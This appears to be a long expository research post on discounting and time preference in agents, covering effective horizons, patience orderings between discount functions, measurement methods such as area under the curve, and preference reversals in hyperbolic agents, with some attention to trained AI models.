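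An average-reward agent and an exponential agent can value the same future differently, even when γ is very close to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for three, 0 for four, and so on. The average settles at one half. But every exponential agent has a fixed effective horizon, and the runs eventually become much longer than it. From then on, almost all the rewards within the horizon are 0 at the start of a run of zeros and 1 at the start of a run of ones. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.9999 delays this but doesn't prevent it.

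The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter test in 1962. A policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, is Blackwell-optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. Suppose job A pays 1 unit per step forever, starting now, and job B pays nothing for 100 steps and then 2 units per step forever. Job A is worth 1/(1 − γ) and job B is worth 2γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ), so B is better when γ¹⁰⁰ is above one half, or γ is above about 0.9931. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore takes job A, while a Blackwell-optimal agent takes job B. If job B also offers an optional bonus of 10 units at the first step, an average-reward agent is indifferent to it, but a Blackwell-optimal agent accepts it because it raises the total at every γ.

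Blackwell-optimal agents are thus as patient as average-reward agents about permanent differences in reward, but they also take temporary differences into account. A Blackwell-optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. None exists for Hutter's growing prize, because the best step to collect the prize keeps getting later as γ approaches 1. It is step 10 or 11 for γ = 0.99 and step 100 or 101 for γ = 0.9999.

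### Agents that care about one date

Lattimore and Hutter require only that an agent give some weight to at least one present or future step. Their definition therefore includes an agent that cares only about the state of the world on a single date, such as a builder who wants a house to be standing on day 1,000 and doesn't care whether it is standing on any other day.

On day 0 the builder's effective horizon is 1,001 days for any ε below 1, because all the weight is on day 1,000. On day 999 the horizon is two days. The builder's total weight is 1, the same as that of a myopic agent that cares only about the present step. The weight has no half-life, because it starts at zero.

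A second builder who cares equally about every day up to day 1,000 has nearly the same effective horizon, 991 days at ε = 0.01. But only the first builder would live in misery for 999 days to improve the house slightly on day 1,000. The effective horizon measures how far the weight extends but not how it is distributed within that distance.

### Where the number misleads

Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect the agent's choice. Ignoring them is guaranteed to do little harm only if the size of rewards is limited, for example to the range from 0 to 1. Without such a limit, an agent with γ = 0.99 will give up 1 unit of reward now for 153 units 500 steps later, even though its effective horizon is 459 steps.

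Like γ, all these horizons depend on the length of a step. At one second per step, 459 steps last less than eight minutes; at one day per step, they last more than a year. If an engineer makes a robot decide ten times per second instead of once but leaves γ at 0.99, the robot's 1/(1 − γ) falls from 100 seconds to 10. This makes the robot less patient, even if the engineer didn't intend it. To keep the old preference, the engineer would have to raise γ to 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999. For a language model, a step might be one word fragment, one use of a tool or one whole conversation, and if the steps vary in length, no single conversion from steps to hours is correct.

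The term "effective horizon" also has an unrelated meaning. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses it for a measure of how difficult a problem is to solve by reinforcement learning. The measure is roughly how many steps ahead a learner must search to find the best next action, if it evaluates each position it reaches by playing randomly from there. A problem with a distant reward can still score low if random play usually reaches the reward after a few good moves. The measure describes the problem, so it could be the same for two agents with very different preferences.

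The most serious mistake is to infer a trained model's preference horizon from the γ its developers used. In Hutter's and Leike's theory, an agent maximises discounted reward by definition, so γ is part of the agent's preferences. When developers train a neural network, γ is a setting of the learning algorithm that determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards. Developers may choose it for reasons unrelated to what the model should value. Leike introduces discounting because an infinite sum of rewards may diverge, and Lattimore and Hutter list mathematical simplicity among the reasons for the exponential form. They add, though, that a discount function also lets a designer adjust how myopic an agent is.

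Even if developers choose γ to express the preference they want, training can only correct choices that occur during it. Suppose every training choice is between 10 units now and 20 units in five steps, and the developers use γ = 0.99, which favours waiting. A model would also wait if it had learned to discount exponentially with any γ above about 0.871, to discount hyperbolically with k = 0.1, or only to pick the larger number. Among the exponential discounters alone, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) could be anything from about 8 steps to infinity. More varied choices would narrow the range, but mainly for delays like those in training.

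The formula can give a horizon that is longer or shorter than the model's own. If developers use γ = 1 for a task that always ends after ten minutes, the formula gives an infinite horizon, although a model that cares about nothing after those ten minutes would do perfectly well. Conversely, a model trained with a low γ, such as 0.9, might want reward in the distant future, like Carlsmith's coin collector, as long as this never reduces its immediate reward during training.

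## When one agent is more long-term than another

We can compare two agents without assigning either a horizon. Suppose we offer both the same postponements, each replacing a reward with another reward at a later date. Agent A is at least as patient as agent B if A accepts every postponement that B accepts, and strictly more patient if A also accepts some that B refuses. This definition assumes that an agent always gives the same answer to the same offer, so agents that choose partly at random need a different comparison.

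### The patience ordering

Suppose that A and B have the same utility function u, and that an offer replaces an amount x at delay s with an amount y at a later delay t. B accepts if D_B(t)·u(y) is at least D_B(s)·u(x). Dividing both sides by D_B(s)·u(y) gives

D_B(t)/D_B(s) ≥ u(x)/u(y).

The left side is the share of its weight that a reward keeps when it moves from s to t, and the right side depends only on the offer. A therefore accepts everything that B accepts if

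D_A(t)/D_A(s) ≥ D_B(t)/D_B(s) for all s earlier than t.

If this condition fails for even one pair of dates, A is not at least as patient as B. Suppose that a reward moved from the earlier date to the later one keeps 80 per cent of its weight for A and 90 per cent for B. If the earlier reward has a utility of 85 and the later one a utility of 100, B accepts the postponement and A refuses it. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013) gives essentially this proof for what it calls the patience order. It states the condition in an equivalent form, that D_A(t)/D_B(t) never falls as t increases. When time comes in steps, it is enough to check each step, because the share kept over a longer delay is the product of the shares kept over its steps.

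If agents have the same utility function, we can always rank two exponential agents by γ and two hyperbolic agents by k, where a smaller k means more patience. Agents with different kinds of discount function are only sometimes comparable. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 is less patient than an exponential agent with γ = 0.99, because it discounts the first step more heavily and later steps equally. But we cannot rank it against an exponential agent with γ = 0.95, because the exponential agent is more patient over the first step and less patient over all later steps.

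### Discount functions that cross

The ordering is therefore partial, meaning it leaves some pairs of agents unranked. The following table compares an exponential agent with D(t) = 0.9^t and a hyperbolic agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t). The last two columns give the extra value each agent needs, when choosing today, to wait one more day for a reward due on day t.

| Day t | Weight, exponential | Weight, hyperbolic | Extra needed, exponential | Extra needed, hyperbolic |
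|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.385 | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.313 | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| 12 | 0.282 | 0.294 | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.143 | 11.1% | 2.9% |

The exponential agent gives more weight than the hyperbolic agent to every date from day 1 to day 11, and less from day 12 on. But the hyperbolic agent is more patient about one-day postponements after day 4. Suppose both agents can have 10 units today or 18 in five days. The later reward is worth 10.6 units today to the exponential agent, so it waits, but only 9.0 to the hyperbolic agent, so it takes the 10 units. If they instead choose today between 10 units on day 10 and 11 units on day 11, the exponential agent prefers the earlier reward and the hyperbolic agent prefers the later one, even though the exponential agent gives more weight to both dates.

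We therefore cannot rank agents by which gives more weight to each future date. If both agents' lives ended on day 11, the exponential agent would give more weight to every future date, but we still could not rank them. Two agents with the same total weight can also differ in patience. The agent with a fixed cut-off at 100 steps has the same total weight as the exponential agent with γ = 0.99, but it will wait until step 99 for even the smallest gain and will not wait from step 99 to step 100 for any reward.

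Neither agent in the table is more long-term than the other overall, but we can still make narrower comparisons. The exponential agent is at least as patient about any postponement that ends by day 5, and the hyperbolic agent is at least as patient about any that starts on day 4 or later. For postponements that start before day 4 and end after day 5, which agent is more patient depends on the dates.

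### Whole plans and decisions to stop

According to *Delay aversion* (Benoît and Ok, 2007), Horowitz's *Comparative impatience* (1992) ranked agents by their choices between plans that pay out on several dates and cross once. Two plans cross once if one pays at least as much as the other up to some date and no more after it. If an agent prefers the plan that pays more at first, a more impatient agent should prefer it too. Horowitz assumed continuous time, and Benoît and Ok report that two agents who discount exponentially are then comparable only if their utility functions are the same apart from scale and starting point.

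Benoît and Ok use separate time steps and a simpler test. An agent chooses between an extra reward at an early date and a different extra reward at a later one, on top of whatever it is already due to receive. One agent is more delay averse than another if it chooses the early reward whenever the other does, whatever the two were already due to receive. The test assumes that agents prefer more to less and have continuous preferences, but not that they discount exponentially or even add up value date by date. Benoît and Ok prove that it gives the same ranking as Horowitz's comparison of whole plans, adapted to separate steps. For agents that add up value date by date and have the same utility function, the test reduces to the ratio condition above.

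This test is hard to satisfy when utility functions differ. It can never rank two agents that have the same discount function but differently curved utility functions. This is partly because an agent may want to even out its rewards. An agent due to receive nothing today and 10 units on every later day might take an extra 10 units today, but might prefer them tomorrow if tomorrow were the day it would receive nothing. Benoît and Ok therefore also define a weaker ordering, called impatience, that compares agents only when each is due to receive the same amount every day.

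Quah and Strulovici show that a more patient agent stops an activity, such as a job search or an experiment, no earlier than a less patient one. They assume that both agents face the same payoffs, that they can stop at any time, and that the payoff from stopping is never negative. The result holds even when the payoffs are random.

Without these assumptions, the more patient agent may stop first. Suppose a contract pays 10 units now and costs 14 in five days, and signers cannot leave early. An agent with γ = 0.9 signs, because the later cost counts as only 8.3 units today. For an agent with γ = 0.95 it counts as 10.8, so that agent refuses. If both could leave after the first payment, both would sign, take the 10 units and leave. A patient agent may also finish an unpleasant task early because the task will get worse with time. In another of Quah and Strulovici's examples, the agent can control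 how fast it works, and a patient agent accepts a small loss at the start to reach the profitable stage sooner, so it finishes sooner. How long an agent persists is therefore poor evidence of its patience unless we know what it could gain by stopping.

*Comparative Patience* (Whitmeyer, 2024) proposes a stricter ordering, in which the more patient agent must never lose a larger share of a plan's value than the other agent when some of the rewards are delayed. Suppose that agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.9 will each receive 10 units today and 1 unit on day 30, and that the 1 unit is then delayed by a day. The first agent loses about 0.1 per cent of the plan's value and the second only 0.04 per cent, so the first is not more patient in Whitmeyer's sense. Whitmeyer proves that if the future is unlimited, this ordering never ranks two exponential agents with different discount factors. But the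 second agent loses less only because it hardly cared about day 30 in the first place, which is a strange reason to deny that the first is more patient. The ordering based on accepted postponements is better suited to comparing long-term preference.

### The area under the discount curve

Experimenters often want a single score that can rank any two agents. Myerson, Green and Warusawitharana (2001), in *Area under the curve as a measure of discounting*, proposed one that does not require fitting a theoretical discount function. For each of several delays, the experimenter finds the immediate amount that the agent values as much as a given later amount. These immediate amounts are called indifference points. The experimenter then plots each indifference point, as a fraction of the later amount, against its delay, as a fraction of the longest delay tested, and joins the points with straight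 lines. The score is the area under these lines. It is 1 for an agent that does not discount and close to 0 for one that discounts very steeply.

The score agrees with the patience ordering whenever that ordering applies and both agents face the same test. If A is at least as patient as B and they have the same utility function, A's curve is never below B's, so A's area is at least as large. The score also ranks agents whose curves cross, but that ranking depends on the longest delay tested. The following scores are for the exponential and hyperbolic agents above, assuming that utility is proportional to the amount and that the experimenter tests every day up to the limit.

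| Longest delay tested | Area, exponential | Area, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.619 | 0.551 |
| 30 days | 0.303 | 0.325 |
| 100 days | 0.095 | 0.152 |

The exponential agent has the higher score if the longest delay is 23 days or less, and the hyperbolic agent if it is 24 days or more. Each agent's score also falls as the longest delay increases, although its preferences stay the same. We therefore cannot compare scores from studies with different longest delays.

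The choice of intermediate delays also affects the area under the curve. Most experimenters leave wider gaps between long delays than between short ones, and *An alternative approach to calculating Area‐Under‐the‐Curve (AUC) in delay discounting research* argues that this gives the long delays too much influence on the total. In *An Intelligent Exercise Intervention for Enhancing Hot Executive Functions in Children*, for example, children chose between pieces of chocolate at delays from one day to three years. The gap between the last two delays, one year and three years, took up two thirds of the horizontal axis, while the first month took up less than 3 per cent.

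One solution is to space the tested delays equally along the axis, as *Parents, but not their children, demonstrate greater delay discounting with resource scarcity* does. This can also reverse a ranking. If we test the exponential and hyperbolic agents at 1, 3, 7, 30 and 90 days, the usual method gives scores of 0.136 and 0.186, so the hyperbolic agent appears more patient. With equal spacing, the scores are 0.530 and 0.509, so the exponential agent appears more patient. Both methods are legitimate, but they weight the delays differently.

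The size of the reward also affects the score. *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* tested 89 people with delayed rewards of £200 and £10,000, and their average score was significantly higher for the larger reward. A discount function is supposed to depend only on the delay, so the score must also reflect something else, possibly how people value different amounts of money.

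### Curved utility

The patience ordering compares utilities, but an observer sees only amounts. For the agent with γ = 0.95 per day and square-root utility for grain, a delivery of x sacks after t days is worth 0.95^t·√x. Squaring this gives 0.9025^t·x, which ranks all possible deliveries in the same order. The agent therefore makes the same choices between single deliveries as an agent with γ = 0.9025 that values every sack equally, and an observer cannot tell the two agents apart, however many such choices they make. Benoît and Ok note that, more generally, if an exponential agent chooses only between single dated rewards, any discount factor between 0 and 1 can explain its choices, provided we adjust the utility function to match.

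Curved utility can look like patience. Suppose two farmers each have 100 sacks of food and will never get more. The first has γ = 0.95 and values every sack equally, so this farmer eats all 100 today because sacks eaten later count for less. The second has γ = 0.9 and square-root utility, and eats 19 today, saving the rest to avoid days without food. The second farmer saves far more despite having the lower discount factor. This follows an example that Benoît and Ok use to show why discount factors alone are a poor basis for comparison.

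Economists have tried to solve the problem by measuring utility separately, usually through choices between gambles. This assumes that people value money the same way when choosing between gambles as when choosing between dates, and some experiments suggest they do not. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*, avoid this assumption by keeping the amount fixed and changing only the weeks in which a person receives it.

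Suppose a person receives α in each week of some set A and a smaller amount β in every other week of the year. Write C(A) for the sum of the discount weights of the weeks in A. The value of this plan is

C(A)·[U(α) − U(β)] + C(all weeks)·U(β).

Replacing A with another set of weeks B changes only C(A), which becomes C(B). The person therefore prefers A to B exactly when C(A) is greater than C(B), whatever the shape of U. In Attema and colleagues' example, someone is indifferent between an extra $10 a week in weeks 1–30 and the same extra payment in weeks 31–65, so the first 30 weeks have the same total weight as the next 35.

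The method can distinguish the two agents that made identical choices between single deliveries. Each agent chooses between a sack a day for the next ten days, starting today, and a sack a day for a longer period that begins when those ten days are over. The agent with γ = 0.95 and square-root utility chooses the later period if it lasts at least 22 days. The agent with γ = 0.9025 chooses the first ten days even if the later deliveries would continue forever, because those ten days have about 64 per cent of the total weight it gives to all days from today onward. The method only works if the agents eat each sack on the day it arrives. If they could store or trade the grain, the delivery dates would no longer determine when they benefited from it.

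Attema and colleagues tried the method on 104 students in Rotterdam and excluded seven who gave erratic answers, at least two of whom had ignored all future payments because they had no bank account. For the other 97, the experimenters found the week that divided the year into two equally valuable parts, then divided each part in the same way. The first dividing point was on average 24.5 weeks into the year, whereas someone who did not discount would have put it at 26. The results implied a yearly discount rate of 35 per cent. A traditional method, which required 20 more questions about gambles to measure utility, gave the same rate.

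The method assumes that people add up value week by week, so that payments common to both plans do not affect the choice. Attema and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the same dividing point in two ways. The difference between the two measurements was statistically significant in one of the two tests, but it was small. In that test, 54 of the 97 students gave the same answer both times, and 80 gave answers no more than a week apart.

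### Agents that want different things

We can compare the patience of a farmer who wants grain and a collector who wants stamps without knowing how many stamps are worth a sack of grain. Each agent only has to trade its own good at one date against the same good at another. If the collector finds 10 stamps today exactly as good as 12 in five days, the ratio is 1.2, and the unit cancels. Multiplying the collector's utility function by a thousand would not change any of its choices, so the ratio would stay the same.

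The results for agents with different utility functions also rely on trade-offs within each agent. Benoît and Ok look at how much later consumption an agent needs to make up for losing a little earlier consumption. For agents that add up value date by date, one is more delay averse than another if it needs at least as much later consumption in every situation. *Delay Aversion Under a General Class of Preferences* (Mutlu, 2013) extends the result to a wider class of agents and shows that comparing consecutive periods is enough.

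However, these results concern agents that consume the same good. With different goods, a ratio of 1.2 for stamps and 1.5 for grain may reflect curvature rather than patience, since 50 per cent more grain might benefit the farmer less than 20 per cent more stamps would benefit the collector. Attema and colleagues' method avoids this problem too, because the answers are lengths of time. Suppose the collector finds a stamp a day for the first ten days as good as a stamp a day for the next 14, while the farmer needs 22 later days of grain to make up for the first ten. The collector is then more patient over those dates. The comparison requires that, apart from discounting, each day's stamp is worth the same to the collector and each day's grain is worth the same to the farmer.

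An agent may also be more patient about one good than another. Gong found that Chinese and American participants discounted the benefits of using the environment significantly more than they discounted money, but discounted the value of its mere existence about as much as money. They also discounted gains more than losses. One person might therefore be more patient than another about money but less patient about the environment.

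## Preferences that reverse as time passes

An agent may be patient today and impatient next week about the same pair of rewards, although it has learned nothing new. Such an agent is time-inconsistent, meaning that its ranking of dated outcomes changes merely because time has passed.

### One reversal in numbers

Suppose the hyperbolic agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t) can sell its crop for 10 units on day 10 or for 18 units on day 15. The table shows how much the agent values each sale on the day it considers the choice.

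| Day of the judgment | 10 units on day 10 | 18 units on day 15 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 4.50 | wait |
| 5 | 5.00 | 6.00 | wait |
| 8 | 7.14 | 7.50 | wait |
| 9 | 8.33 | 8.18 | sell |
| 10 | 10.00 | 9.00 | sell |

For more than a week the agent plans to wait for the later sale, but it changes its mind on day 9 and sells on day 10. Viewed from day 0, the extra five days reduce the weight of the later sale by only a quarter, but by day 10 they halve it. For an exponential agent with γ = 0.9, five extra days always reduce the weight by 41 per cent. This agent therefore always values the later sale about 6 per cent more than the earlier one, so it waits. Lattimore and Hutter give a human example in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

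Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that people who are free to reconsider a plan generally will not keep to it, even if everything turns out as they expected. Prelec (2004), in *Decreasing Impatience*, credits the psychologist George Ainslie with working out, from 1975 onwards, what this means for impulsiveness and self-control. Laibson's 1997 article on quasi-hyperbolic discounting helped make such preference reversals a standard topic in economics.

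Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving a date more or less weight. Someone may care about drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is their birthday. Only the first reason changes as the day approaches. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that reversals depend on measuring time from the present, not on the shape of the curve. If the agent in the table had permanently assigned its day-0 weights to calendar dates, day 15 would still have three quarters of the weight of day 10 when day 10 arrived. The later sale would then be worth 13.5 against 10, so the agent would wait.

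### Fixed and moving horizons

Lattimore and Hutter turned this into a general theorem. Write w(k, t) for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

w(k, t) = α(k) · w(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

An agent will keep its plans if its later weights are its earlier weights multiplied by a constant, because multiplying all the weights by the same number changes no choice. If the ratio between two dates' weights changes, some pair of rewards on those dates will reverse the agent's preference. For the hyperbolic agent, the weight of day 15 relative to day 10 falls from 0.75 to 0.5 between day 0 and day 10. Its preference will therefore reverse whenever the day 10 reward divided by the day 15 reward lies between those figures, as it does for rewards of 10 and 18, whose ratio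 is 0.56.

If weights depend only on delay, the theorem allows only exponential discounting, as Strotz had already shown for continuous time. But weights may also depend on the date. Suppose a worker cares equally about every hour until five o'clock and about nothing afterwards. At noon and at three o'clock, each remaining hour before five has the same weight, so the worker is consistent. A worker who always cares only about the next five hours is inconsistent, because rescaling the weights this worker has at noon cannot produce the weights at two o'clock. Half past six has zero weight at noon and full weight at two.

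This inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with a growing prize like the one in Hutter's example, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the next, and so on. An agent that always cares about only the present step and the next one plans to collect the prize at the next step. When that step comes, it makes the same plan again, so it never collects the prize. An agent with a five-hour moving horizon would also never collect it, because it would always plan to do so in the last hour it cares about.

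Lattimore and Hutter think chess programs with a moving horizon rarely have serious problems, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. They also prove that an agent whose weights nearly satisfy the theorem loses little by its original standard. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off an exponential function after a long enough delay.

A horizon can also lengthen without causing reversals. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that gives each step t of its life the weight t^−β, with β above 1. Its effective horizon grows as it ages, but the relative weights of any two future steps stay the same, so its preferences stay consistent over time. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated agents with exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting in a simple environment and reproduced several of these theoretical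 results in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*.

### Irrational or only unusual?

*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019) is a post about whether AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. In the comments, Krueger and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, discussed whether a short horizon is irrational. Krueger suggested that a system with a million-year horizon might be irrational in one sense, because its preferences would be time-inconsistent, yet still pursue its goals extremely well. Shah thought the system sounded rational. When Krueger asked about a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second, Shah called the preference weird but still saw nothing irrational in it. A person might similarly want ice cream in the next half hour and not care much after that.

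Shah and Krueger turned out to have different agents in mind. Shah meant an agent that cares about the next five seconds and, two seconds later, cares only about the remaining three. Krueger meant an agent that always cares about the next five seconds, and cited finite-horizon versions of AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learning agent. Shah then agreed that Krueger's agent seemed less rational and less competent at pursuing goals.

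The theorem supports that conclusion, since a million-year horizon is inconsistent if its end moves and even a five-second horizon is consistent if its end is fixed. An agent that cares only about the present step fails the theorem's condition, but it never reverses a preference because it has no earlier preferences about later steps.

Krueger also objected that a real agent can only estimate the current time, so one cannot simply build the date into its goal. Shah replied that an agent must also estimate any other fact it cares about, such as whether someone has won a medal. An agent with a bad clock may miss its deadline, but its mistake about the time does not make its preferences inconsistent.

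### Following, foreseeing and binding

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) distinguishes three ways an inconsistent agent may behave. A naive agent makes a new plan at every moment and follows it as long as it seems best. A sophisticated agent foresees that its preferences will change and looks for a plan that none of its later selves will want to abandon. A precommitted agent forces its later selves to carry out the present plan.

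Suppose that on day 0 a buyer offers the hyperbolic agent 10 units for the crop on day 9, and the agent must answer at once. The offer is worth 3.57 today. A naive agent expects to wait for the 18 units, which are worth 4.50 today, so it refuses. It then sells on day 10 for 10 units. A sophisticated agent knows that it would sell on day 10 for 10 units, which are worth only 3.33 today, so it accepts the offer.

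Foresight can also lead to odd choices. Suppose the only binding contract available gives 18 units on day 20. The sophisticated agent signs because the contract is worth 3.60 today, although the agent could get 18 units on day 15 if it could trust itself to wait. Prelec calls such a choice dominated, since another option gives at least as much sooner.

It can be hard to find a plan that later selves will follow. Strotz proposed that the agent replace its discount function with an exponential one that falls at the same rate at the present moment. According to the economist Encarnacion, Robert Pollak judged this solution faulty in 1968 and proposed another. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game, each controlling one action. They prove that there is always at least one plan that no player has reason to leave, given what the others will do, but there may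 be several. For the growing prize and a two-step horizon, there are two such plans, one that collects at odd-numbered steps and one that collects at even-numbered steps. The first self would choose the even-numbered plan, wait one step and get 2/3, which is far better than waiting forever.

The hyperbolic agent could carry out its original plan by binding itself in advance. On day 0 it would pay up to 1.17 units, the difference between 4.50 and 3.33, for a contract that forces it to wait until day 15. A penalty of more than 1 unit for selling early would also work, because selling on day 10 would then bring less than the 9 units that waiting is worth on that day. The agent prefers to wait only until shortly before day 9, but if it signs by day 8, it will wait on day 10 even though it would then rather sell. Anyone who watched only its later behavior would see it wait, as the exponential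 agent does.

If the contract first becomes available on day 9, the agent will refuse it, and might even pay to make sure that it can sell the next day. Binding can also favour the short term. Strotz points out that people bind themselves when they borrow for an immediate pleasure and leave their later selves with the debt.

Strotz took his nine-month salary over twelve months, even though he lost interest on the money. Lattimore and Hutter's example is a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning because it is harder to resist in the evening. Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if the future were certain, but uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open.

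### How fast impatience declines

Patience and consistency are different quantities. An agent's discount rate measures how impatient it is at a given delay, while its tendency to reverse depends on how that rate changes as the delay grows. Prelec's measure is

P(t) = −[ln D(t)]″ / [ln D(t)]′,

where the marks denote second and first derivatives. This is the speed at which the discount rate falls, as a proportion of its current level. It is zero for an exponential agent, whose rate is constant. For the hyperbolic agent it is k/(1 + kt), or 20 per cent per day at the present and 10 per cent per day at a delay of five days. Prelec proves that one agent scores at least as high as another at every delay exactly when it is open to dominated choices in every situation where the other is. This holds for both naive and sophisticated agents.

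Calculating P requires the whole discount function. Rohde (2010), in *The hyperbolic factor*, offers a measure that needs only two indifferences. The hyperbolic agent finds 10 units today as good as 20 in five days. If we delay the 10 units by five days, we have to delay the 20 by ten days to keep the agent indifferent. Write t for the original delay of the larger reward, σ for the extra delay of the smaller reward and τ for the extra delay of the larger one. The hyperbolic factor is

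(τ − σ)/(tσ) = (10 − 5)/(5 × 5) = 0.2.

Another agent might give each delay the square of that weight, 1/(1 + 0.2t)². It is much less patient, because it wants 40 units in five days, instead of 20, to give up 10 today. Yet if we delay its 10 units by five days, we again have to delay the larger reward by ten days to keep it indifferent, so its hyperbolic factor is also 0.2. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 per day is less patient than either, but its factor is zero and its preferences never reverse. The measure does not depend on the shape of the utility function, because both indifferences use the same two amounts.

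For quasi-hyperbolic agents the factor is zero except at the present. Bleichrodt, Potter van Loon and colleagues (2017), in *Beta-Delta or Tau-Delta?*, propose measuring inconsistency by ln β / ln δ, which depends on δ as well as β. They prove that at most this many future selves can disagree with the present one. If β = 0.6, the measure is 50.8 when δ = 0.99 and 4.8 when δ = 0.9, so at most 50 later selves can disagree in the first case and four in the second.

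### The money pump

A trader can exploit the naive hyperbolic agent. Suppose that on day 0 the agent has a contract to sell its crop for 10 units on day 10. The trader offers to exchange it for a contract that pays 18 units on day 15, for a fee of 0.5 units. The agent agrees, because the exchange raises the value of its contract by 1.17 units. On day 10 the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another 0.5 units. The agent agrees again, because it would get 9.5 units now after the fee, and it values 18 units in five days at only 9. The agent now has its original contract back but has paid 1 unit in fees, and the trader can repeat this with every crop. Critics of inconsistent preferences take such losses as evidence that the preferences are irrational.

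A sophisticated agent would refuse the first exchange because it knows it would later reverse the trade. This only partly answers the argument, because the same agent will pay for a binding contract or accept 18 units on day 20 instead of day 15. An agent that never revises its plan avoids the second exchange. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* makes a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of trades that an agent accepts one by one but together guarantee a loss.

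Another reply is that the agent does not contradict itself at any single moment. Wheeler shows that hyperbolic preferences can satisfy a set of coherence axioms within each moment. Strotz likewise saw nothing plainly irrational in a conflict between present and later selves, provided the agent takes the conflict into account. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". On that view, the money pump exploits a disagreement between several parties, but they all share the same crop, so the agent still ends up poorer by every self's standards. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that only some ways of caring about time are rational.

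Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, go further and argue that a properly forward-looking agent will be inconsistent. Such an agent cares about its overall well-being in every future period, which already includes its concern for later periods. Suppose it gives its overall well-being a weight of 0.4 on day 1 (tomorrow), 0.16 on day 2 and 0.064 on day 3. Value on day 2 then counts through well-being on day 2, with weight 0.16, and again through well-being on day 1, with weight 0.4 × 0.4, for a total of 0.32. Starting from today, the weights on value itself are 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. An agent that counted only tomorrow's overall well-being would discount exponentially, so the argument depends on the reason for also counting well-being on later days directly.

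Uncertainty about risk can also produce a hyperbolic curve. *Time and Effort Discounting* gives the example of meat that hyenas might steal in the next ten minutes. If the meat is still there after a year, a theft in the following ten minutes is unlikely. Suppose an agent does not discount but thinks the crop could rot at any time, at a constant rate it does not know. If its beliefs about that rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 per day, the crop's chance of lasting t days is 1/(1 + 0.2t), which is the hyperbolic agent's discount function. But this agent does not reverse its preference. If the crop is still sound on day 10, the agent concludes that the rate is probably low and puts the crop's chance of lasting five more days at 0.75. The later sale is then worth 13.5, so the agent waits as planned.

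## Occasional and consistent preference for the long term

The hyperbolic agent changes its mind about the crop on a predictable day, because the earlier sale has come close. Other agents favour the long term only some of the time, even when the delays stay the same. Suppose an agent chooses 100 times between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, and takes the later reward ten times. At least four kinds of agent could produce this result.

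A noisy agent always prefers the sooner reward but sometimes picks the later one by mistake. A changeable agent has a different discount function on each occasion, and about one time in ten it is patient enough to wait. A compartmentalised agent is patient only about certain matters, such as its pension, and ten of the 100 choices were about its pension. A mixed agent always cares a little about the long term and much more about the near term, so it waits only when it gives up little by waiting.

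If these agents faced the same 100 choices again, the compartmentalised and mixed agents would wait on the same ten occasions as before, while the noisy and changeable agents would probably wait on different ones. A language model that gives patient answers on some occasions and impatient ones on others could be like any of these four agents.

### Noise around a stable preference

Economists usually describe a noisy agent with a random-utility model. On each occasion the model adds a random error to the value of each option, and the agent takes the option with the higher total. It therefore picks the later option x over the sooner option y when

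U(x) + ε(x) > U(y) + ε(y),

where U is the discounted value of an option and ε is an error drawn separately for each. In the most common version, the logit model, the chance of picking x is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[U(x) − U(y)])).

The parameter λ is the agent's precision, and a larger λ means fewer mistakes. The agent with γ = 0.95 values waiting five days for 15 units at 11.6 and selling today at 10. It waits 83 per cent of the time if λ is 1, but only 54 per cent if λ is 0.1. Its preference is the same in both cases, so how often it waits depends on noise as well as patience.

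A more patient agent does not always wait more often than a less patient one, even when both are equally noisy. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows this with two income streams that each pay $15,000 a year, one with an extra $5,000 in year 5 and the other with an extra $6,000 in year 10. The same problem arises when an agent can sell its crop for 10 units on day 5 or 12 units on day 10. The third column below gives the chance that it chooses the later sale in the logit model with λ = 1.

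| Discount factor γ | Value of later sale minus sooner sale | Chooses later, noise in the values | Chooses later, noise in the discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +1.34 | 79% | 93% |
| 0.95 | −0.55 | 37% | 33% |
| 0.9 | −1.72 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.7 | −1.34 | 21% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 43% | 0.1% |

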